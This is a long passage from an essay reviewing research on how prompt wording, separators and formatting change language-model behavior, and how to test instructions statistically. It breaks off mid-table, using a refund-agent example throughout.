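Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, extended the case to models from 2024. When a prompt contains several worked examples, a line break usually separates them. They tried 30 characters as the separator and changed nothing else. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, the gap between the best and worst character was 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. Llama-3.1-70B, almost nine times the size of the 8B model, still had a gap of 16 points.

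OpenAI's GPT-4o had the largest gap, scoring 78.6 percent with "@" and 33.0 percent with "?". Three characters caused most of that gap, and GPT-4o scored between 65 and 79 percent with each of the other 27. Su and colleagues also had to extract GPT-4o's answers from its generated text, so they may have misread some. The effect also depended heavily on the test. On ARC-challenge, a set of school science questions, the gaps for the four open models ranged from 2 to 10 points.

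The study found that line breaks and exclamation marks work well for all three open model families. The pattern did not hold for GPT-4o, for which the exclamation mark was the third-worst character and the line break was slightly below average.

Another result gives defenders of literal compliance some support. When Su and colleagues added a line to the prompt saying which character separated the examples, average accuracy rose. On a test of common sense, Llama-3.1-70B's average went from 52 to 78 percent, and the gap between characters shrank from 40 to 18 points. This suggests that part of the problem was an underspecified prompt. But the same line made Llama-3.1-8B harder to predict, because the gap grew from 29 to 46 points even as the average rose from 30 to 58 percent.

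These tests are weak evidence about today's agents, because they all used short tasks with no tools and companies have released several generations of models since then. They do show that the effect persisted for several years after GPT-3.

### Whether a model swayed by form is compliant

Defenders of literal compliance can reply that these models were never compliant. An agent that complies with two equivalent texts should do the same thing under both. If a colon changes a model's behavior, the model must have failed to comply with at least one version. On this view, the experiments don't show what a compliant agent would do.

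The reply fits some of the evidence well. A model has clearly not complied if it writes a word containing the forbidden letter, or if it judges whether one sentence follows from another when asked about grammar. Webson and Pavlick considered whether their models ignored the prompts, and rejected this because some kinds of prompt worked consistently better than others. But the defender only needs the models to be unreliable at following instructions, as they are when they follow an instruction in one wording but not in another.

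It fits less well where an instruction leaves something open. In the discounted order example, an agent could compare the limit with the order total under one wording and with the payment under another, and comply both times. Many of the chatbot requests that Cao and colleagues used are similarly open. For example, even a weak story about a curious five-year-old satisfies a request for one. To cover such cases, the defender must also require the agent to fill gaps the same way however the author phrases the instruction, which goes beyond obeying the text.

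The reply also weakens the original claim by making the premise about wording part of the definition of compliance. The claim is now that if an agent complies in this demanding sense, whoever wrote its instructions can foresee its errors by reading them. That may well be true, but there may be no existing system that complies in this sense, and none of the models in these experiments did so consistently. The shop can't apply the claim to the refund agent without knowing that the agent qualifies, and it can't learn that from the refund line. It would have to run the agent on many rewordings and compare the results, and by then it would have observed much of the behavior it had hoped to predict. The claim's defender also needs to specify such a test in advance. Otherwise every failed prediction could count as noncompliance, and no evidence could count against the claim.

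A weaker conditional might be more useful. If equivalent wordings never change the probability of an action by more than some small amount ε, a reader who predicts that probability correctly for one wording will be off by at most ε for any other. GPT-3.5's median accuracy spread of 6.4 points doesn't establish that it meets a standard like this on half of the tasks, because answers can change more than accuracy does. A model that scores 80 percent under each of two layouts could give different answers on as many as 40 percent of the items if it errs on different items under each. A quarter of the tasks also had spreads of about 15 points or more, and a reader could not tell from the text which tasks those were.

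People who prefer agents that infer intent can make the same reply. An agent that always identified what its author wanted would also treat equivalent wordings alike, because the author wants the same thing. If both sides may assume ideal agents, sensitivity to wording favors neither, and the literalist keeps only the original advantage that a literal agent makes no hidden guesses. With real models, sensitivity to wording is a problem for both sides, but a more serious one for the literalist, who was relying on the text to reveal the errors.

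## The case that the sensitivity is overstated

A defender of literal compliance can also argue that equivalent wordings change behavior much less than the critics' experiments suggest. If so, an author can mostly read instructions for their meaning and ignore the phrasing.

### Right answers marked wrong

Most of the critics' experiments measured accuracy, so they needed an automatic way to check answers. Two common methods are easy to run but rigid.

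Log-likelihood scoring, the method used in the stereotype task, takes the most probable valid option as the model's answer. It uses only the probabilities of what the model would write next, which works for a multiple-choice question if the model is about to write a letter. But if the prompt tells the model to reply "The answer is [choice]", a model that follows this instruction will begin with "The", so the letters A to D all have tiny probabilities at that point. Their ranking may have little to do with the letter the model would have written three words later.

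Answer matching compares the model's written answer with a reference answer. It fails when a correct answer takes an unexpected form. One common score for questions about stories counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets half marks if the reference is "50 years". A new prompt that leads the model to spell out numbers would lower the model's score without making its answers less correct.

Hua, Tang and colleagues measured how much scoring mistakes matter in *Flaw or Artifact?*. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 paraphrased prompt templates for each benchmark and no random sampling, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare each response with the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini scored Gemma-2's written answers, accuracy averaged 90 percent,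 with a standard deviation of half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge gave nearly the same results. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023, the standard deviation fell from 14 points to 2 when a model did the judging, so the low sensitivity isn't limited to newer models. Rule-based scoring gave results about as steady as the judge's on math problems, where the scoring program recognized equivalent expressions.

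This weakens some of the critics' evidence. Both methods that Sclar and colleagues used on the stereotype task are rigid, and a judge that understood the answers might have found a smaller gap between the layouts.

The best reply comes from a check Hua and colleagues ran on their own results. For each benchmark, they sampled 50 questions, collected one model's answers under all 12 templates, and had three students mark every answer. Gemma-2 answered the multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4.1-mini answered the others.

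| Benchmark | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 80% |
| MATH (math problems) | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 52% |
| All six | 73% |

Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence that templates hardly affect correctness. But on 27 percent of the questions, and on 48 percent of those from GPQA Diamond, at least one template changed whether the answer was judged correct. Gemma-2's average on ARC-Challenge barely moved, with a standard deviation of half a point, yet its answers to 7 of the 50 sampled questions were right under some templates and wrong under others. Gains on some questions must therefore have offset losses on others.

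The table does make the instability look worse than a comparison of two wordings would, since a single dissenting template breaks the agreement. The study also reports Fleiss' kappa (κ), a measure of agreement beyond chance, and this limits how often two templates picked at random can have led to different verdicts:

disagreement = (1 − κ)(1 − Pₑ) ≤ (1 − κ) / 2

Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, which is at least one half when there are two possible verdicts. κ was 0.81 overall and 0.67 for GPQA Diamond, so two templates disagreed on at most about 9 percent of all the questions and 16 percent of the GPQA ones. Gemma-2 was probably guessing on many of the GPQA questions, and a small change to the prompt can easily change a guess. However, comparing verdicts misses some changes in answers, because a model that switches from one wrong option to another is wrong both times.

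A stable average is enough for the shop to estimate what share of refund requests its agent will mishandle, but not to predict what the agent will do with the discounted $60 order.

A judge model also follows an instruction, so its verdicts may themselves depend on wording. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 models judging tasks in two wordings, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". The models had to choose from a small fixed set of answers, which leaves little room for the scoring errors above. The researchers also ran each wording twice and subtracted run-to-run variation:

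cost of rewording = agreement between repeated runs − agreement between wordings

Rewording the prompt made models less likely to repeat their answers, by an average of 5.7 points when judging facts and 18.1 points when rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. The drops were 3 to 5 points when choosing the more relevant passage or the better response. These smaller drops did not clearly exceed the 2-point threshold for a meaningful effect once the analysis allowed for similarities between models from the same company. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same coherence rating 92 percent of the time when the prompt was identical and 74 percent when it was reworded.

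So at least some sensitivity remains in recent models when scoring is not the problem. However, nobody independently checked that the paired instructions were equivalent, and a new phrase may change which answers score a 4 instead of a 3. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a bigger effect from a much smaller test. With 20 runs per prompt, two equivalent judging prompts produced different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases, though a close vote can flip by chance.

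None of this invalidates the main result of *Flaw or Artifact?*. Its judges had the easier task of comparing a response with a known answer, and their verdicts closely matched the students'.

### Incomplete prompts

Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* that much of the measured sensitivity comes from prompts that never state the task. One of their "minimal" prompts is a film review followed by "All in all, the film was". The program then checks whether the model gives a higher probability to "positive" or "negative", although a natural continuation would be something like "a delight". Their "instruction" prompts name the task and the permitted labels.

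One study compared minimal prompts with instruction prompts on three tasks, using ten prompts of each kind. It tested three small Llama models, each with and without instruction tuning. Under minimal prompts, the labels often had probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, so the scoring program was ranking words that the model would almost never have written. With log-likelihood scoring for both kinds of prompt, switching the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to instruction prompts on the MMLU exam raised its average accuracy from 51 to 69 percent and reduced the standard deviation across the ten prompts from 20.7 points to 0.7.

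Pecher and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. In the middle layers, these classifiers recovered the right label nearly as well under minimal prompts as under full ones. The models had apparently computed the answer, and the minimal prompts mostly interfered with their output.

Pecher and colleagues list the prompts of Zhao and colleagues and of Sclar and colleagues as incomplete. That description fits Zhao's film-review prompts better than Sclar's prompts, which included an instruction, and it doesn't fit the paraphrases that Mizrahi and colleagues tested. Pecher and colleagues acknowledge that studies with complete prompts have also found large effects, though often from larger changes.

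If the sensitivity is overstated, people who write detailed instructions need to worry less about exact wording. The best evidence for this comes from experimental economics, where researchers write long codebooks that tell human annotators how to label messages. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) used three such codebooks as prompts for four models, including OpenAI's GPT 5.4. When the task was to classify how many steps ahead a player was thinking, GPT 5.4's accuracy rose from 47 percent with one-line descriptions to 81 percent with the full codebook.

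With the full codebook, changing the prompt's format significantly changed accuracy in only one of 12 comparisons for GPT 5.4 and in none for the two Qwen models. Translating the codebook into Turkish or German and back changed accuracy by less than a point for all four models when the prompt contained no worked examples. But with one-line descriptions, half of the format changes significantly affected the accuracy of the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 9B, with some raising it and others lowering it.

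This suggests a more modest version of the literalist's premise, that meaning determines behavior once the text is specific enough. The shop could state which amount it compares with the $50 limit and how to handle gift cards. With fewer questions left open, the agent's behavior would depend less on incidental wording. The edit might still cause problems elsewhere.

Even in the study by Pecher and colleagues, full instructions did not always help. When the untuned Llama-3.2-3B classified film reviews, full instructions lowered its average accuracy from 83 to 78 percent and raised the standard deviation from 5 points to 12. All three untuned models also did worse at sorting news articles by topic when given full instructions. Pecher and colleagues conclude that instructions alone can't remove the sensitivity, but that instruction-tuned models given worked examples avoid most of it.

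The codebook study has a different weakness. Çelebi and Penczynski compared formats with McNemar's test, which looks only at messages that the model labeled correctly under one format and incorrectly under the other. If b messages were right only under the first format and c only under the second, the usual statistic is:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If a new format corrects 60 labels and makes 60 others wrong, the statistic is zero, even though 120 labels have changed. The test is suited to checking whether a format improves accuracy. It can't show that individual labels stay the same, and the stable averages on ARC-Challenge didn't show that either.

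The researchers also kept only messages on which two human annotators had agreed. According to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models' labels generally vary more across prompts on texts where human coders disagree, significantly so for six of the models tested. Excluding the disputed messages therefore probably removed many of those whose labels depend most on the prompt's wording. The discounted $60 order is a similar case, since two clerks might disagree about it.

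Çelebi and Penczynski describe their material as a best case because the messages came from games with fixed rules and the codebooks were based on formal theory. A shop can't describe every situation its agent will meet in as much detail.

They also suggest that an author can recognize a complete prompt by its stability under rewording. This is sensible practical advice, but if stability is the only test of completeness, no result could count against the claim. Building stability into the definition of compliance has the same flaw.

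### How people respond to the same changes

People react to wording too, so it may be unfair to treat the same reaction as a defect in models. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* found that people, like models, reliably ignore irrelevant instructions and do well on the underlying task. It is therefore not a defect when a model carries on with its task after a remark about bonito flakes, but T0++'s answers to the grammar prompt still are, because that prompt clearly asked for something else.

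Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, made a more direct comparison. They asked people and five open models to rate how offensive a text was or to name the emotion in it, and changed the prompt in the same ways for both. Ten people answered for each combination of text and prompt, and each person saw only one version of a task's prompt. Each model answered 100 times. The researchers compared the answers under the original prompt (P) with those under a changed one (Q), using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

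JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a set of answers is. The divergence is zero when the two prompts produce the same mix of answers. It averaged 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models, but this doesn't show that people are more sensitive, because two groups of ten will differ by chance even if they read the same prompt. The standard deviation across prompt changes is more informative. It was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models, so the choice of change mattered much more for models.

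They also tested whether each change had a statistically significant effect on people. The table compares those results with their description of the models.

| Change to the prompt | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Different labels to choose from | Significant on both tasks | Largest shifts |
| Definitions added | Offensiveness only | Moderate shifts |
| Request for a confidence score | Offensiveness only | Moderate shifts |
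| Request to be careful | Emotion only | Weak shifts |
| Same labels in another order | Offensiveness only | Substantial shifts |
| Typo in a label | Emotion only | Measurable shifts |
| Labels in capitals | Neither task | Measurable shifts |

The capitals were the only change that affected models without clearly affecting people. Li and colleagues conclude that typos and reversed labels affect people less than models, but both changes had a significant effect on people in one of the tasks. The request to be careful affected people much more than it affected models.

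The significance tests may overstate how sensitive people are. They treat all the answers as independent, although each person rated about 20 texts, so a few unusual raters could shift the results for many texts. With 18 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, about one should come out significant by chance even if there were no real effects.

The largest effect that people and models shared, which came from changing the wording of the labels, is also weak evidence of prompt sensitivity. Finer or stronger labels change the question, and even synonyms for emotions rarely match exactly, so people's answers should change. Changing the order or capitalization of the labels comes closer to preserving the meaning, and people were generally steadier than models under those changes. The comparison with people is therefore a defense of models mainly in cases where they had good reason to change their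 answers.

A more sympathetic reading is that wording changes the answer in cases that were already close, for people and models alike. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports a link between human disagreement and prompt sensitivity that fits this reading, although the link's strength and direction varied across models.

Even if models were no more sensitive to wording than people, an author could not predict their behavior from the instructions any better. A shop that found its clerks equally sensitive would learn only that its instructions are an imperfect guide to what clerks do, too. Clerks also differ, so one clerk's odd reading affects only the orders that clerk handles, whereas if one model handles every order, a phrase that makes it more likely to give refunds can affect thousands of them.

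*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares wording effects in models with those in surveys. Reordering the clauses of a labeling prompt produced results that differed by 8 to 28 percentage points from those of other phrasings, while replacing words with synonyms made no significant difference. Survey researchers manage wording effects by testing their questions on a small group first, and the paper recommends that people who use models to label text similarly test their prompts against paraphrases.

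## The case for testing instructions instead of reading them

The shop could also run the agent a few hundred times instead of arguing about what its refund line implies. Supporters of this approach think an agent's behavior can be predicted from a record of trials but not from the instruction text. If the agent forwarded discounted $60 orders in 90 of 100 trials, the shop should expect it to forward about 90 percent of them once deployed. The trials used the actual wording, so the results already include whatever effect it has.

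### Many phrasings and pinned versions

Evaluation researchers came to this position because tests with a single instruction had misled them. Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that such a test shows very little about a model, even whether it is better than another. For 15 of 25 tasks, they found two valid paraphrases of the instruction under which more pairs of models swapped places than kept their order. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Making just one kind of harmless change to the prompts, such as adding typos, altered the models' ranking in 63 percent of cases.

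OpenAI warns customers in *Prompt engineering* that even two versions of a model from the same family can respond differently to the same prompt. It recommends pinning an application to one dated version, such as the April 14, 2025 version of GPT-4.1, and building a set of tests to run whenever the prompt or the model changes.

Mizrahi and colleagues agree that different users need different figures. Someone comparing models in general might want the average over many phrasings, while a company building one product can choose the phrasing that works best and ignore the rest. But even a shop that pins its model and settles on one refund line has good reasons to know how much phrasing matters, because its staff will edit the prompt sooner or later and its customers will word the same request in many ways.

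### Estimating many phrasings from few runs

Testing 100 phrasings on 1,000 cases takes 100,000 runs, even at one run each. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced a method called PromptEval that carries out a small fraction of these runs and estimates the rest. It borrows a formula from educational testing, where it predicts whether a student will answer a question correctly. Here a phrasing takes the student's place:

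P(phrasing i gets case j right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

θᵢ measures how well the phrasing works and βⱼ how hard the case is. A phrasing with θ = 2 has an 88 percent chance on a case with β = 0 and a 50 percent chance on a harder case with β = 2.

PromptEval spreads the available runs evenly, so that every phrasing and every case gets about the same number. It then finds the values of θ and β that best fit the results. Each phrasing's estimated score combines its observed results with the formula's predictions for the cases it wasn't tested on. Sorting these scores gives an estimate of their distribution across phrasings, including the median and the low scores. More elaborate versions also use features of the phrasing, such as whether it contains colons, so that results for one phrasing also inform the estimates for similar ones.

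On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated the distribution of scores across 100 prompt templates with the number of runs normally used to evaluate two. The middle of the distribution was easy to estimate, but the extremes usually took more runs. This is a drawback for a cautious developer, who cares most about the worst phrasings.

In PromptEval's formula, a phrasing with a higher θ has a better chance of success on every case. If a rewording fixes the gift card orders and breaks the discounted ones, PromptEval may still estimate the average about right, but its predictions for individual orders will be wrong.

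### Running the trials

The shop should start with phrasings a real author might use. It could ask several employees to write the refund rule independently, or have a language model paraphrase it and a person check the results. The check matters because annotators working with Mizrahi and colleagues rejected about 10 percent of the paraphrases for one benchmark and 16 percent for another.

Twenty paraphrases from one model also can't show how differently the shop's next manager might write the rule. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) makes a similar point about choosing test problems, noting that a sample from a single source gives no way to estimate how much sources differ.

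The shop should then run each phrasing several times, since single runs like those of Romanou and colleagues can't separate the effect of wording from run-to-run variation. The right number of runs depends on the purpose. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether a small Llama model refuses harmful requests, and found that one run matched the majority verdict of 20 runs for 92.5 percent of prompts, while three runs matched it for 95 percent. Estimating how often a prompt fails takes more runs, and *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that such estimates stabilize after about 20 to 50. Even then, 50 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of almost 6 percent. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) sensibly recommends setting a target for precision and continuing until the estimate reaches it or the budget runs out.

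After the runs, the shop should report the mean, the spread and the worst phrasing. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models validated paraphrases of factual and math questions. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 points, but on some combinations of model and test, up to 47 percent of the questions got conflicting answers. They suggest reporting how many questions a model gets right under every phrasing and how many under at least one. Both figures depend on the number of phrasings, so the report has to include that number too.

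Which phrasing does worst is also partly luck. Suppose the agent fails 10 percent of the time under each of 20 phrasings, so wording has no effect. If the shop runs each phrasing 15 times, the chance that at least one fails four or more times, an apparent failure rate of at least 27 percent, is still 68 percent. Before blaming the phrasing, the shop should run it again and count only the new results. Luck also affects which phrasing scores best. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changes from one evaluation to the next. It recommends choosing prompts by a cautious lower estimate of their score instead of the score itself.

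### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose the shop runs one prompt 300 times with the discounted order and the agent never mishandles it. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 percent, so the shop can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below that. In general, the limit after n clean runs is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

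Now suppose the 300 clean runs came from 20 phrasings, with 15 runs each. The shop wants to know about phrasings it hasn't tried, and repeating a phrasing gives information only about that phrasing. The sample size is therefore 20, and the formula gives 14 percent. Even if about one in seven of the phrasings that authors might write failed every time, the shop would still have a 5 percent chance of picking 20 good ones.

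The table shows what the shop can conclude from 300 runs with no failures, depending on how it divides them. This assumes that the shop draws its phrasings at random from those that authors would use.

| Phrasings | Runs of each | Highest plausible failure rate for a phrasing it tried | Highest plausible share of phrasings that always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1% | 95% |
| 20 | 15 | 18% | 14% |
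| 100 | 3 | 63% | 3% |
| 300 | 1 | 95% | 1% |

A shop that will use one fixed prompt should choose the top row. One that expects frequent edits should choose something near the bottom.

Treating the 300 runs as independent would be a mistake when they share phrasings. Let ρ be the correlation between runs of the same phrasing, which is 0 if phrasing makes no difference and 1 if it settles the result. With R runs of each phrasing, the 300 runs are worth roughly this many independent ones:

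300 / (1 + (R − 1)ρ)

For R = 15, that is 300 when ρ is 0, about 38 when ρ is 0.5, and 20 when ρ is 1.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this correlation for programming problems instead of phrasings. They had 16 models attempt 99 problems five times each, and the median correlation between attempts at the same problem was 0.74. Pooling all the attempts made the error margins for predicting performance on new problems about half as wide as they should have been.

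Zhou and colleagues also worked out when repetition is worth the money. If w is the variation between runs of the same problem and b the variation between problems, the best number of runs for each problem is:

R = √((w / b) × (cost of a new problem / cost of a run))

In their data, w/b was about 0.28, so five runs made sense only if a new problem cost almost 90 times as much as a run. Two or three runs were enough to estimate w and b. The formula also works for phrasings, although w/b may be quite different. Paraphrases are cheap even when a person checks them, so the shop would probably learn more from testing 100 phrasings than from running each of 20 phrasings 15 times.

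### Where trials fall short

All 300 runs used the same discounted order, so they don't show how the model would handle the $400 order that a customer paid for mostly with a gift card. A test covers only the cases that somebody thought to include, and variations in form are even harder to foresee. Few prompt writers would think to test the character that separates their examples, although Su and colleagues found that it can matter a great deal.

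Inputs that look ordinary can also cause failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) varied the names and numbers in simple math problems to create about 100,000 versions of each. In a problem about juggling balls, 82 percent of the errors by one small OpenAI model occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Nobody would have guessed that from reading the problem, so the result favors testing. But the researchers could list every version of the problem in advance, which a shop can't do with its customers' messages.

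Even with such a list, measuring rare failures takes many runs. Kim and colleagues calculate that plain random testing needs about 10 million runs to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. Their own method looks for values that tend to accompany failures, tests those more often, and corrects the estimate for the extra testing. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs. An average can also hide rare failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall score for agents because an agent could behave well 99 percent of the time and do catastrophic harm in the other 1 percent.

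Test results also go out of date. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 on 60 requirements for tasks such as writing product descriptions. Performance got worse in 22.9 percent of cases. It fell by more than 20 points for 5.9 percent of requirements when the prompt didn't state them, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Pinning the model version postpones this problem, but companies eventually retire old versions. Rabanser and colleagues call for tests to be repeated over time, noting that the rest of the agent's surroundings also change. A new database format could invalidate the shop's results even if the model stays the same.

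Long tasks take more computation to test. If an agent makes 100 tool calls per run, 300 runs take 30,000 calls, and that covers only one situation. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times in its original form and also tested five paraphrases. This is more than most agent evaluations do, and it is enough to compare models across many tasks. But an agent that succeeds all five times at a particular task could still fail at it 45 percent of the time.

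### What reading still contributes

Testers have to choose their cases, and the instructions are a good place to look for them. A tester who reads "under $50" can try orders of $49.99 and exactly $50, and one who knows the database will also try discounts and gift cards. The tester only needs to notice where the agent might go wrong, not predict what it will do.

The most important test cases may be for requirements the prompt leaves out. Yang and colleagues collected requirements from existing prompts, from brainstorming about possible failures and from errors in models' outputs. Models reliably met requirements the prompt didn't mention 41 percent of the time, but only 23 percent of the time when the requirement applied just in certain situations, such as warning about bad weather. The researchers recommend keeping a list of all known requirements, stated or not, and checking every one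 after each change to the prompt or model.

Trials also need a standard of success. The shop can run the discounted order a thousand times to measure how often the agent forwards it, but it still has to decide whether forwarding is an error. That depends on what the refund line should mean, which the literalist wanted authors to settle before the run.

A team that relies on trials no longer claims to foresee errors by reading the instructions. It may still be able to trace errors to the text and correct them by removing or rewriting a line, rerunning the same cases and comparing the failure rates. The comparison needs enough runs to distinguish an improvement from luck. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 10 to 5 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the team would need about 430 independent runs of each version.

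## How much of the variation comes from wording

A team that tries several phrasings on several cases can also calculate how much of the variation in its results comes from the phrasing and how much from some cases being harder than others. Romanou and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, did this for eight models. Their test suite, Brittlebench, alters questions from existing benchmarks in 15 ways that shouldn't change the right answer, such as adding typos or paraphrasing. The figures here come from the October 2026 revision of their paper.

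### Splitting the variance

Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and call this score Y. Its total variance, over all questions and phrasings, is the variance between questions plus the average variance within a question:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

D is the question and P is the phrasing. The first part measures how much the questions differ in their average scores, where each average is taken over phrasings. It is large when a model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. The second part measures how much the score on a single question varies with phrasing. If the model gets a question right under a share q of the phrasings, the variance for that question is q(1 − q), and the second part is the average of these variances over all questions. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total.

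Suppose a model answers four questions under four phrasings:

| Question | Phrasing A | Phrasing B | Phrasing C | Phrasing D | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right | 0 |
| 2 | right | right | right | wrong | 0.1875 |
| 3 | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | 0.1875 |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | |

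Half of the 16 answers are right, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average variance within a question is about 0.094, which makes the brittleness score 0.375. The remaining 0.156 is variance between questions.

Every phrasing scores 50 percent, but switching from phrasing A to phrasing D changes the result on two of the four questions. A developer who compared only the averages would wrongly conclude that wording made no difference. Tran (2026) reports a real case of this in *perturber*. Swapping easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", in science questions barely changed the average accuracy of any model tested, but it changed about fifty answers for each model. Tran scored answers by which option the model ranked highest, a rigid method that can exaggerate such changes.

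A brittleness score of one half doesn't mean that half of the answers change. If p is the model's accuracy on a benchmark, the chance that two randomly drawn phrasings give different results on a question is:

2 × brittleness score × p(1 − p)

This includes cases where the same phrasing comes up twice, which matter little when there are many phrasings. A model with 80 percent accuracy and a score of one quarter would change its result on 8 percent of questions. A model with 65 percent accuracy and a score of one half would do so on 23 percent.

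### What Brittlebench found

Phrasing accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open-weight models, both large and small, and for more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how many percentage points some of the changes lowered accuracy, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Original accuracy | Typos | Extra spaces between words | Quotation marks at both ends | Worst of three paraphrases |
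|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 4.3 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.3 | 9.4 | 21.6 | −1.8 (a gain) |

Romanou and colleagues give the largest loss as about 21 percent, but this figure is in percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B lost half of its accuracy when five quotation marks came before and after the text. Some of this loss may come from badly formatted answers, because the scoring program accepted only a letter inside a particular tag. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the quotation marks lowered the same model's accuracy from 33 to 11 percent. Guessing would usually score well above 11 percent on multiple-choice questions, so the model probably gave many answers that the program couldn't read.

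Typos lowered scores more than paraphrases did in all five models. This is mildly reassuring for people who write instructions, since they can correct their spelling and are more likely to reword a line than to fill it with errors. But GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and it may have made the questions easier by putting them into more standard language. Paraphrasing also cost GPT-5 5.7 points, while the other models had only small losses. The GPT-5 estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 0.7 to 12.4 points when the researchers resampled the six benchmarks.

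Most of these changes also affect the question rather than the standing instructions. In the shop, they are more like a customer's badly typed message than a new version of the refund line. Whoever wrote the refund line can't control how customers type, so the agent could still surprise them even if it handled every rewording of the line consistently.

Step-by-step reasoning helped only a little. The researchers tested it on Claude Opus 4.5 with three kinds of change: typos, missing common words and extra spaces. Accuracy fell by 2.79 points without the reasoning and 2.38 points with it. They excluded questions for which a program couldn't find an answer in the response, which may partly explain why these losses are smaller than the ones in the table. The changes also lowered the quality of the reasoning, as graded by GPT-5.

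Phrasing accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, while the difficulty of the questions mattered more on the other four benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have become about equally competent on the first two and now differ mostly in their robustness to phrasing. On GPQA, guessing may also contribute, as it probably did for Gemma-2.

### How far to trust these shares

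The researchers ran each prompt only once, so their second part includes run-to-run variation. Their appendix gives a fuller version that separates it, with the total as the sum of three parts:

- the variance between questions
- the average variance between phrasings of the same question
- the average variance between runs of the same phrasing

One run per prompt isn't enough to tell the last two apart. The model may have failed question 2 in the worked table because of phrasing D, or it may have a 75 percent chance of success under every phrasing and have happened to fail once. Romanou and colleagues therefore describe their figure as an upper bound on the share of the variation that phrasing causes. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero, which should keep run-to-run variation small but may not remove it.

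When Bellibatlu and colleagues reworded judging prompts, run-to-run variation could account for almost a third of the changes in Claude Opus 4.7's coherence ratings. If something similar held for Brittlebench, wording would still matter, but less than the published shares imply.

The score also depends on which changes the researchers chose, and harsher changes would raise it. Their default setting gives every word a 50 percent chance of a typo, which is far more typos than most people make. When they applied two changes at once, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU fell by as much as 45 points.

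Some changes that look harmless in a question cause failures in other tasks. In a coding test, edits such as splitting and misspelling words reduced Qwen3-32B's success rate from 37 percent to 1 percent because the model copied the errors into its programs. For example, a variable called "number" became "numbe r", which kept the program from running.

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably lowered its scores, since it did worse than Qwen3-32B even on the original questions. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

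### Later models

The evidence on newer models covers a narrower task and doesn't break down the variance, but it does include repeated runs. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer 100 short requests in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words and collected three responses to each prompt. The table shows the average for 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and, with reasoning turned off, GPT-5.5. N is the required number of words.

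| Wording of the rule | Responses with exactly N words |
|---|---|
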